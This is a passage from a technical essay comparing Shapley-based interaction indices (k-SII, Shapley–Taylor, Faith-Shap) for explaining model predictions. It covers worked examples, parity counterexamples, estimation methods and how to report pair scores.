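where R runs over the groups that contain S and have more than k members. At k = 2, a group of r > 2 features gives −2(r−2)/(r(r+1)) of its coefficient to each single feature and 6/(r(r+1)) to each pair. For r = 4, these shares are −1/5 and 3/10, which turn the bonus of 12 into −2.4 and 3.6.

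For groups of size k, the score is also a weighted average of joint effects, with

p(k,t) = [(2k−1)!/((k−1)!)²] · (k+t−1)!(n−t−1)!/(n+k−1)!.

This is the Beta(k,k) entry in the earlier table of distributions. With weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the pair {1,2} in F scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 4.2 = 5.6.

### Scores that depend on which groups are included

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) let the regression include any chosen set of interactions, rather than every group of up to k features. They prove that dividing each interaction's score equally among its members still recovers the exact Shapley values. This works because, for any fixed interaction scores, the best single-feature scores are the Shapley values of what the interactions leave unexplained. An interaction term with score Φ_L has a Shapley value of Φ_L/l for each of its l members, so including it lowers each member's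 single-feature score by Φ_L/l, and the equal division adds that amount back.

For feature 1 in F at k = 2, the calculation is −1.4 + (5.6 + 3.6 + 3.6)/2 = 5. Dividing the Shapley–Taylor scores the same way gives 1 + (4 + 2 + 2)/2 = 5. This division gives the Shapley values for every index that satisfies the four axioms, because the members of R are interchangeable in u_R and must receive equal shares. Agreement with the Shapley values therefore doesn't help in choosing among these indices.

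The interaction scores depend heavily on which other groups the fit includes. If {1,2} is the only pair allowed in F, its score is 14 instead of 5.6, features 1 and 2 score −2 each, and features 3 and 4 keep their Shapley values of 4. The pair's score rises because no other pair can account for the bonus.

### Where k-SII and Faith-Shap diverge

With three features, k-SII and Faith-Shap give the same scores at k = 2. Only the full triple's coefficient has to be divided, and both indices give half of it to each pair. Each pair's share is the mean of the index's distribution of x, which is uniform for k-SII and Beta(2,2) for Faith-Shap. Both distributions have a mean of 1/2. Efficiency then fixes each single feature's share at (1 − 3/2)/3 = −1/6.

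With four features, a pair's share of the largest coefficient is the mean of x², which depends on the distribution's centre and spread. It is 1/3 for the uniform distribution and 3/10 for Beta(2,2), which is more concentrated around the middle. The corresponding single-feature shares are −1/4 and −1/5.

| k | Index | Feature 1 or 2 | Feature 3 or 4 | Pair {1,2} | Each other pair | Each triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
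| 1 | All three | 5 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 2 | Faith-Shap | −1.4 | −1.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | – |
| 2 | k-SII | −2 | −2 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 3 | Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Faith-Shap | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | k-SII | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 6 |

At k = 4, all three return the Möbius coefficients.

The gap becomes much wider for larger groups. These are the totals for a product of twenty features whose output is 1:

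| k | Index | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k-SII | −9 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | Faith-Shap | −1.71 | 2.71 | – | – |
| 3 | k-SII | 22.7 | −85 | 63.3 | – |
| 3 | Faith-Shap | 1.99 | −8.39 | 7.40 | – |
| 4 | k-SII | 22.7 | 200 | −506.7 | 285 |
| 4 | Faith-Shap | −1.84 | 14.59 | −30.90 | 19.15 |

Shapley–Taylor gives a total of 1 to groups of size k and 0 to all smaller groups. The Faith-Shap totals alternate in sign but stay bounded for any fixed k. At k = 2, they approach −2 and 3 as the product grows, while the k-SII totals grow without limit.

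### Inflated pairs or impoverished single features

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the SII inflates pair scores, which can give main effects the wrong sign. Their own index, Shapley–Taylor, does not have this problem. In their example x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, it gives each feature a score of 1 and divides c equally among the three pairs, as they expect.

The objection does apply to Faith-Shap. The example has three features, so at k = 2 Faith-Shap gives the same scores as the corrected SII: c/2 for each pair and 1 − c/6 for each feature. In F, Faith-Shap gives every feature a score of −1.4 even though each one adds at least 1 in every context. At k = 3, it gives the pair {1,2} a score of −0.4 even though the pair's joint effect is never below 2.

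The sign comes from the weights. With four features and k = 2, Faith-Shap weights a single feature's contributions by 0.7, 2/15, 1/30 and −0.2 for contexts of size 0, 1, 2 and 3. k-SII has the same defect, with a negative weight of −0.25 on the largest context. With twenty features, the defect is much smaller in Faith-Shap, where the weight is about −0.09 compared with −0.45 in k-SII.

*Faith-Shap* makes the opposite criticism of Shapley–Taylor, that the distribution axiom favours the top order at the expense of the lower ones, because every score below the top order comes from the empty context alone. The Shapley value of a single feature takes account of every context, and *Faith-Shap* argues that there is no reason to give this up once an explanation includes pairs.

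The top order loses information too. At k = 2, the single-feature scores use only v(no features) and the values of single features. By efficiency, the pair scores must add up to whatever is left of v(all features), so their average doesn't depend on any subset with 2 to n − 1 members. Individual pair scores can still differ, but they all equal the average when all the features are interchangeable. This is why pairs in the five-player votes had the same Shapley–Taylor score at every threshold of two or more votes. No player can pass such a proposal alone, so the single-player scores are always 0.

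Faith-Shap does distinguish these rules, but for the majority rule it gives each player 0.2 and each pair 0, so the vote looks like a simple sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised the SII for giving every pair zero in a majority vote, where they think the function is "all about interaction". If that criticism is valid, it applies to Faith-Shap as well.

Experience with text models suggests that the indices differ mainly at the lower orders. *Faith-Shap* explains a BERT model's ratings of film reviews at k = 2 and finds that Faith-Shap, Shapley–Taylor and the SII pick out similar pairs of words, but it describes the single-word scores from Shapley–Taylor and the SII as less meaningful. The Shapley–Taylor score for a word is the rating of a review containing only that word minus the rating of an empty review.

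Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same kind of score useful. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", they found that "A" had almost no effect by itself but a strong interaction with "crisp". They concluded that the model gives the adjective more weight at the start of a review. This conclusion depends on the main effect measuring the word alone. Both judgements are qualitative, and they differ in whether they concern a word's effect by itself or across many contexts.

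*Faith-Shap* also calls the recursive and distribution axioms less natural than the original four. But its own restriction to regression solutions serves the same purpose, since the original four don't determine a unique index without it. At k = 1, the Shapley value is an average over equally weighted context sizes, an efficient division within each ordering and a best weighted fit. For larger k, each index keeps a different one of these properties. The SII keeps the equally weighted context sizes, Shapley–Taylor keeps the efficient division within each ordering, and Faith-Shap keeps the best fit. Because the Shapley value has all three properties, it gives no basis for choosing which one to keep.

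### Is faithfulness a neutral requirement?

No explanation of F at k = 2 can match every value, so requiring the closest possible match to v still involves deciding which errors matter, even if it may seem less controversial than requiring the explanation to follow a recursion. The table shows the actual output minus the predicted output for inputs of each size.

| Index | No features | One | Two | Three | All four | Sum of squared errors |
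|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 0 | 168 |
| k-SII | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 96 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −3.6 | 0 | 83.5 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 3.75 | 45 |

For the three efficient indices, the errors at sizes 1 and 3 differ by 6, because the predictions for the bonus are y on one feature and y + 6 on three, whatever the value of y. If the scores are not symmetric, the average errors differ by the same amount. An efficient explanation at k = 2 can therefore divide this gap between the two sizes but not remove it. Shapley–Taylor puts all of it on inputs with three features, k-SII divides it equally, and Faith-Shap puts 2.4 on inputs with one feature and 3.6 on inputs with three.

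Faith-Shap has the lowest weighted squared error, the quantity it is defined to minimize, at 19.8 against 21 for k-SII and 39 for Shapley–Taylor. k-SII keeps the largest error as small as possible, because a gap of 6 forces some error of at least 3 and k-SII never exceeds that. Shapley–Taylor is best if only inputs with few features matter. Giving each single feature a score of −5, the pair {1,2} a score of 8 and the other pairs 6 would make the explanation exact for every input with at least three features. This might suit someone who thinks a model's outputs are meaningful only when most of the input is present.

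The axioms determine the coalition weights, rather than a judgement about which inputs matter. With twenty features, inputs with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent receive about 30% of the total finite weight. Defining faithfulness with this emphasis is hard to defend for a language model, since a review reduced to one word is very different from the text the model normally receives.

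Requiring efficiency also makes the fit worse. Faith-Banzhaf has no infinite weights, and its sum of squared errors is only a little more than half that of Faith-Shap, but it predicts 14.25 for the full input instead of 18. The explanation is supposed to explain the full input, so most users would probably accept larger errors elsewhere, and a worse average fit, to get that prediction right.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the pairwise SII is the optimal solution to a weighted regression when there are at least four features. The regression starts from the additive prediction based on the Shapley values and fits pair scores to the remaining errors. Each pair lowers the prediction by half its score whenever exactly one of its members is present. With *n* features in total, subsets of size *a* have weight 1/C(*n*−4, *a*−2) when *a* is between 2 and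 *n* − 2. For all other sizes, the weight grows towards infinity.

In this regression, a subset and its complement always receive the same correction, because they split the same pairs. For F, the Shapley values predict 5 for the input with only feature 1 (4 too high) and 13 for the input with the other three features (10 too high). The SII correction is (6 + 4 + 4)/2 = 7, halfway between the two errors, which is why k-SII divides the gap equally.

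Fumagalli and colleagues prove the result only for pairs. For larger groups, they offer conjectures supported by numerical tests, and the regression needs an additional adjustment. They also criticize Faith-Shap because its scores depend on k and because no general formula was known for its lower-order scores in terms of joint effects. *Faith-Shap* treats the dependence on k as an advantage, because an explanation limited to pairs has to account for larger effects differently from one that includes triples. A Faith-Shap score should be reported with its value of k, since feature 1 in F scores 5, −1.4, 1.6 and 1 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

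### Estimating the scores

When Faith-Shap appeared, the regression gave it a practical advantage. *Faith-Shap* counts how many model evaluations each index needs to bring the average squared error of its pair scores below 0.001.

| Task | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews of 15 words | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Bank marketing data with 17 features | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

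The compared scores also come from different estimators. The Faith-Shap scores come from a regression with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, while the others are averages over random orderings. For the SII, an ordering provides information only about pairs whose members are adjacent in it, so any given ordering is no use for most pairs. The regression in *KernelSHAP-IQ* removes this limitation, and it estimated pair scores more accurately than three sampling methods on bike-rental and housing data.

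*PolySHAP* explains why a common shortcut works so well for estimating single-feature scores. Many estimators evaluate each sampled subset together with its complement, which produces exactly the same Shapley value estimates as also fitting a correction for every pair of features. The pair corrections are the same for a subset and its complement, whereas the single-feature terms, measured from the midpoint of the prediction, have opposite signs. The two kinds of term therefore don't affect each other when every subset is sampled with its complement.

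The difficulty of calculating the scores exactly depends on how compactly we can represent v. In *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, Hasegawa and Okada (2025) write Shapley–Taylor scores as weighted sums of the values of v. For a group S of size k, the weight on v(A) is (−1)^(k−w) · (k/n)/C(n−1,a−w), where a is the size of A and w is the number of members of S in A. They show that these weights form a tensor train, which is a tensor network whose arrays are linked in a single chain. If v also has this form, a parallel computer can calculate each score quickly. For tensor networks in general, the problem is #P-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely.

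Several indices can be estimated from the same model evaluations. *SVARM-IQ* groups the sampled outputs by how many features outside S are present and which members of S are present, then averages each group. It applies the size weights only when combining these averages, so the same averages can provide top-order scores for the SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. The tree surrogates in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* support up to ten indices. Shapley–Taylor scores below the top order can be computed exactly with few model evaluations. For example, at k = 2 with twenty features, the single-feature scores need 21.

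## What an interaction value shows and what it hides

The three efficient indices, k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, differ only in how they divide the Möbius coefficients of groups larger than the explanation order k. When those coefficients are all zero, all three give the same values.

The uncorrected SII agrees with them only at the top order. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that SII and Shapley–Taylor pair scores always match when no product involves more than two features. The SII's single-feature scores still differ from Shapley–Taylor's, because they are Shapley values and include half the effect of each pair the feature belongs to.

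### The recovery theorem

Whether v has coefficients above k depends on the treatment of absent features as well as on the model. Suppose a model is a sum of functions that each use at most k features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three indices recover such a sum in two cases:

- v is the interventional average;
- v is the conditional average and the features are independent.

Suppose one term of the sum is g(x1,x2), which does not use feature 3. The interventional average draws absent features from their overall distribution, whichever features are present, so adding feature 3 never changes the average of g. This term therefore contributes zero to the coefficient of every group containing feature 3. The same holds for every term and any feature it does not use. Since each term uses at most k features, every group of more than k features has a coefficient of zero. A single fixed baseline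 gives the same result because its values also do not depend on which features are present.

Under the conditional average, knowing feature 3 can change what we expect of features 1 and 2, so a term that uses only two features can produce a three-way coefficient.

The failure can already occur at k = 1. For the model x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, Bordt and von Luxburg find that the conditional Shapley value of feature 1 is

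(1 + ρ/2)x1 − (ρ/2)x2.

With ρ = 0.8, x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, feature 1 scores −0.8, although it has its average value and adds nothing to the output. Its interventional score is 0. Bordt and von Luxburg see this as a purely statistical reason to prefer the interventional average, separate from the causal one. This is a good reason if the question is what the model computes, but someone asking what a feature's value reveals about the output might want the correlation included.

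If two of the efficient indices disagree at the same k, v must have a nonzero Möbius coefficient for some group of more than k features. But two indices can also agree when v has such coefficients. Suppose v is 0 for up to two of four features, 1 for three and 2 for all four. At k = 2, k-SII and Shapley–Taylor both give 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, although every pair's Möbius coefficient is 0. The triples' coefficients of 1 and the full group's coefficient of −2 happen to add up to the same values under both indices. Faith-Shap gives −0.1 to each feature and 0.4 to each pair.

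### Eleven people on one task

*Faith-Shap* compares the indices on a game where the recovery theorem doesn't help. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses p because its members may fail to cooperate:

v(S) = s − p·s(s−1)/2 for s ≥ 2, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

With p = 0.1, two people produce 1.9, six produce 4.5 and all eleven produce 5.5. The paper argues that each person should score about 1 and each pair about −p. Nobody can do the task alone, but the paper rejects a score of 0 for each person because that would ignore what people add to larger teams.

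The table gives the scores at k = 2. The last three columns add up the scores inside a team to predict what the team produces.

| Index | Each person | Each pair | Team of 1 | Team of 2 | Team of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 4.36 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
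| Actual output | – | – | 0 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

Faith-Shap meets both expectations in the paper, Banzhaf meets only the one for pairs, and the SII and Shapley–Taylor meet neither. However, Shapley–Taylor gives the score of 0 that the paper rejects, and 0 is the correct output for a person working alone.

The game suits Faith-Shap unusually well. Without the two-person minimum, v would be a polynomial of degree 2 with the paper's expected scores as its coefficients, and all three efficient indices would return exactly 1 and −0.1. The minimum changes v for only eleven of the 2,048 subsets, those with one person. Faith-Shap fits a polynomial of degree 2 to v, so it comes close to the original polynomial, and its errors are mainly on those eleven subsets.

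Changing those eleven values creates Möbius coefficients of every order. Each group of t ≥ 3 people has a coefficient of t if t is even and −t if t is odd, so the whole team's coefficient is −11. *Faith-Shap* later says that its example games have order 2, but this one does not. If it did, the indices would agree.

The indices disagree about pairs mainly because they weight the smallest contexts differently. A pair has a joint effect of 1.9 when nobody else is present, because neither member could do the task alone. The effect is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more. Shapley–Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the empty context, the SII 10%, Faith-Shap 4.5% and Banzhaf 0.2%. Someone deciding whether to start a team needs the 1.9, while someone adding two people to a team of six needs the −0.1, and no single score can give both.

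The case against Shapley–Taylor is stronger at p = 0.2, where eleven people together produce exactly 0. Shapley–Taylor then gives 0 to every person and every pair, as it would for a task that never produced anything, even though a team of five or six would produce 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191.

In the paper's second game, a family can build up to eleven wind turbines, with costs that rise more slowly as the number grows. According to the paper, pairs should score above zero. They score 0.07 under Faith-Shap and 0.09 under Banzhaf, but −0.12 under the SII and −0.29 under Shapley–Taylor. The first turbine is free because the family already owns one, so the formula is again smooth except for groups of one. The second game therefore largely repeats the first test.

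### Effects that cancel

In the eleven-person game at p = 0.1, the SII of a pair is zero although no context has a zero effect. There are ten context sizes with equal mass, and their effects add up to

1.9 − 1.1 − 8·0.1 = 0.

By the telescoping result, a pair's score depends only on what the first and last people to arrive add. Neither adds anything, so the score is zero. It was zero in the five-player majority vote for the same reason.

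Listing the mean effect for each context size would expose this cancellation but miss cancellation among contexts of the same size. In the function x1x2(x3 − x4), features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of +1 when only feature 3 is present, −1 when only feature 4 is present, and 0 when both or neither are, so the mean effect is zero at every context size. The symmetry axiom makes weights depend only on size, so every index that averages joint effects under that axiom gives this pair a score of zero.

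Raising k to 3 solves the problem here. Features 1, 2 and 3 score 1, and features 1, 2 and 4 score −1.

### Three-way parity

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) distinguish three roles a feature can play. It can contribute something unique, something that other features could replace, or something that appears only in combination. They argue that a single signed number for a pair cannot describe all three, whichever index is used.

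Their proof uses three-way parity. The inputs are three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If any bit is unknown, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaging over the absent bits therefore gives v(S) = 1/2 unless all three bits are present, in which case v(S) equals the output. Apart from the constant, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of the triple, which is +1/2 if the output is 1 and −1/2 if the output is 0.

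The theorem divides the indices into two families. "Faithful" indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, assign zero to every pair, so the three-way effect is lost. "Projective" indices, including the SII and k-SII at k = 2, assign 1/4 or −1/4 to every pair, which makes the three-way effect look like pair effects.

The division depends on an explanation order that the theorem doesn't state for every index. The proof in the appendix refers to "k-SII at order ≥ 3" but gives no order for Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap. It argues that their pair scores depend only on coefficients of up to two features, which is true at k = 3 and false at k = 2. For an input with output 1, the formulas give these scores:

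| k | Index | Each bit | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2 | Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | – |
| 2 | Faith-Shap and k-SII | −1/12 | 1/4 | – |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every index spreads the triple's effect over the pairs at k = 2, but assigns the whole effect to the triple and zero to the pairs at k = 3. The difference between the two families is therefore mostly a difference in k. The effect is missed only if someone computes a third-order explanation and then reads just its pair scores.

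### The proposed alternative

Aghilar and colleagues replace the pair score with a profile for each feature. They measure the gain from adding a feature as the reduction in the model's expected error, then look at that gain in every context:

- uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context;
- redundancy is the gain in the empty context minus the smallest gain;
- synergy is the largest gain minus the gain in the empty context.

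The three add up to the largest gain. In three-way parity, a bit reduces the expected squared error from 1/2 to 0 when the other two bits are already present, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its profile is 0, 0 and 1/2, which is pure synergy.

The profile uses extremes where the indices use averages, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. But it does not show which features combine, or how many. In two-way parity, each bit also has a profile of 0, 0 and 1/2. If a model added the parity of bits 1 and 2 to the parity of bits 3 and 4, all four bits would have the same kind of profile, and the profiles would not show which bits are paired. Aghilar and colleagues therefore also record each pair's largest positive and largest negative joint effect. In three-way parity, all three pairs have a synergy of 1/2, which still does not distinguish one three-way effect from three separate pair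 effects, but the third-order explanation does so directly.

The experiments support part of the argument. On a synthetic dataset with known roles, the estimates correlated strongly with the true roles for uniqueness (0.98) and for synergy between pairs (0.91). For redundancy, the third role the method is meant to separate, the correlations were only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs.

The reported comparison is hard to interpret. On small networks trained to compute three-way parity, Aghilar and colleagues divide the size of their own scores by the size of each index's pair score, and report ratios of 320 for Shapley–Taylor and about 411 for the SII. With a synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4, the ratio for the SII should be about 2. A ratio of 411 requires a pair score near 0.001. Averaging signed scores over many inputs could produce one that small, because scores of 1/4 and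 −1/4 are equally common, but the ratio would then be a poor guide to any single explanation. Faith-Shap also has nearly the same ratio as the SII, although the theorem puts them in opposite families. That result fits the formulas for k = 2, which make the two equal, better than it fits the theorem.

In the most useful result, Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Attention heads move information between words, and these ten came from a known circuit for predicting which name should complete a sentence. One head had a gain of −0.24 by itself and a synergy of 1.02, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of its contribution. The comparison was with single-head tests, so it does not show that an interaction index would have missed it too.

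### The same parity with a different v

The parity scores also depend heavily on the value function. Suppose absent bits take the value 0 instead of a random value, and all three input bits are 1. The output is then 0 with no bits present, 1 with one, 0 with two and 1 with all three.

| | Absent bits random | Absent bits 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output to explain | 1/2 | 1 |
| Möbius coefficient of each bit | 0 | 1 |
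| Möbius coefficient of each pair | 0 | −2 |
| Möbius coefficient of the triple | 1/2 | 4 |
| Pair's joint effect, third bit absent | 0 | −2 |
| Pair's joint effect, third bit present | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pair's SII or Faith-Shap score at k = 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Pair's Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2 | 1/6 | −2/3 |

The model and the input are the same in both columns. With absent bits set to 0, the pair's two joint effects cancel, so k-SII and Faith-Shap at k = 2 give each bit 1/3 and each pair 0. They would give the same values for a simple sum, even though each bit's effect in parity depends entirely on the others.

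The columns still disagree when k is raised to 3, because each set of scores is correct for its own v. The scores computed with random bits describe what someone learns as the bits are revealed, while those computed with a baseline of zeros describe what happens as the bits are switched on.

### How far more detail helps

A defender of interaction indices could reply to Aghilar and colleagues that raising k or reporting a score for each context size already provides the missing information. Both work for three-way parity. At k = 3, the triple has its own score. When absent bits are random, the scores by context size show that a pair has no joint effect until the third bit is present.

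Neither is a complete answer for larger models. With twenty features, an explanation has 210 scores at k = 2, 1,350 at k = 3 and 6,195 at k = 4. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give this growth as a reason interaction indices become hard to interpret. Estimation also gets harder, as the checkerboard experiment showed.

Raising k also fully separates an effect only when k reaches the size of the group responsible. In a parity of six bits, an explanation at k = 3 still spreads the effect over smaller groups and doesn't identify its source. Scores by context size are more informative here because they show that a pair's joint effect stays at zero until the other four bits are present, which points to a six-way effect. But with twenty features, there are 19 such scores for each of 190 pairs, or 3,610 in all, and effects can still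 cancel within a context size.

Scores by context size fail on x1x2(x3 − x4), where an explanation at k = 3 works, and the reverse is true for six-bit parity. A practical compromise is to compute pair scores first, then examine context sizes and larger groups only for the pairs that matter to the decision.

Baniecki and colleagues point to another limitation: a pair score has no direction. To measure the influence of feature j on the score of feature i, their method treats i's score as a game among the other features and computes j's Shapley value in that game. They prove that when the original scores are Shapley values, the influences in the two directions add up to the Shapley–Taylor pair score at k = 2. In F, features 1 and 2 have a pair score of 4, so each contributes 2 to the other's score.

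With Shapley values, the two directions are always equal, so reporting only their sum loses no information. They can differ when the original scores come from gradients. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. For the product x1x2² with a baseline of zero, it assigns a third of the product to the influence of feature 2 on feature 1 and two thirds to the reverse. This asymmetry comes from the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. No interaction index computed from v could show it, because v contains only the outputs with each feature fully present or absent.

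### Reading a reported score

To interpret a pair score, the reader needs to know the index, the explanation order k and the value function. In the eleven-person game, changing only the index changes the score from −0.113 to 0.1. In three-way parity, changing k from 2 to 3 changes the pair score from 1/4 to 0, and changing how absent bits are treated changes the Shapley–Taylor score from 1/6 to −2/3. For SII scores, the reader also needs to know whether the single-feature scores include the Bernoulli correction.

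Choosing a value function includes choosing the scale of the output. Suppose two features each add 2 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from 0. They have no joint effect on that scale. On the probability scale, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.88 with either feature alone and to 0.98 with both, so their joint effect is −0.28. A report can specify the index, the maximum order, the treatment of absent features and the output scale in one line, such as "Faith-Shap, k = 2, interventional average over the training data, log-odds".

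A reader who can query the model can also test whether k is high enough. For each subset in a sample, the reader adds v(no features) to the scores of all the groups inside the subset and compares the total with v for that subset. With an efficient index, the totals match for every subset only if v has no coefficients above k. In the eleven-person game, the Shapley–Taylor total is 1.5 for a team of six that produces 4.5, so the pair scores must contain effects from larger groups. Testing the full input doesn't help, because every efficient index matches it by construction.

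A score of zero means that the weighted effects sum to zero, so the individual contexts are worth checking before concluding that two features act independently. The empty context and the one with every other feature present are a good place to start, since checking both takes at most eight model evaluations for a pair. A nonzero joint effect in either context shows that the features interact. If both effects are zero, the features may still interact when only some of the others are present, as features 1 and 2 do in x1x2(x3 − x4).

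Averaging over a dataset can hide an interaction because positive and negative scores cancel. In three-way parity with absent bits drawn at random, each pair scores 1/4 on half the inputs and −1/4 on the other half, so its mean score is zero. Its mean absolute score is 1/4.
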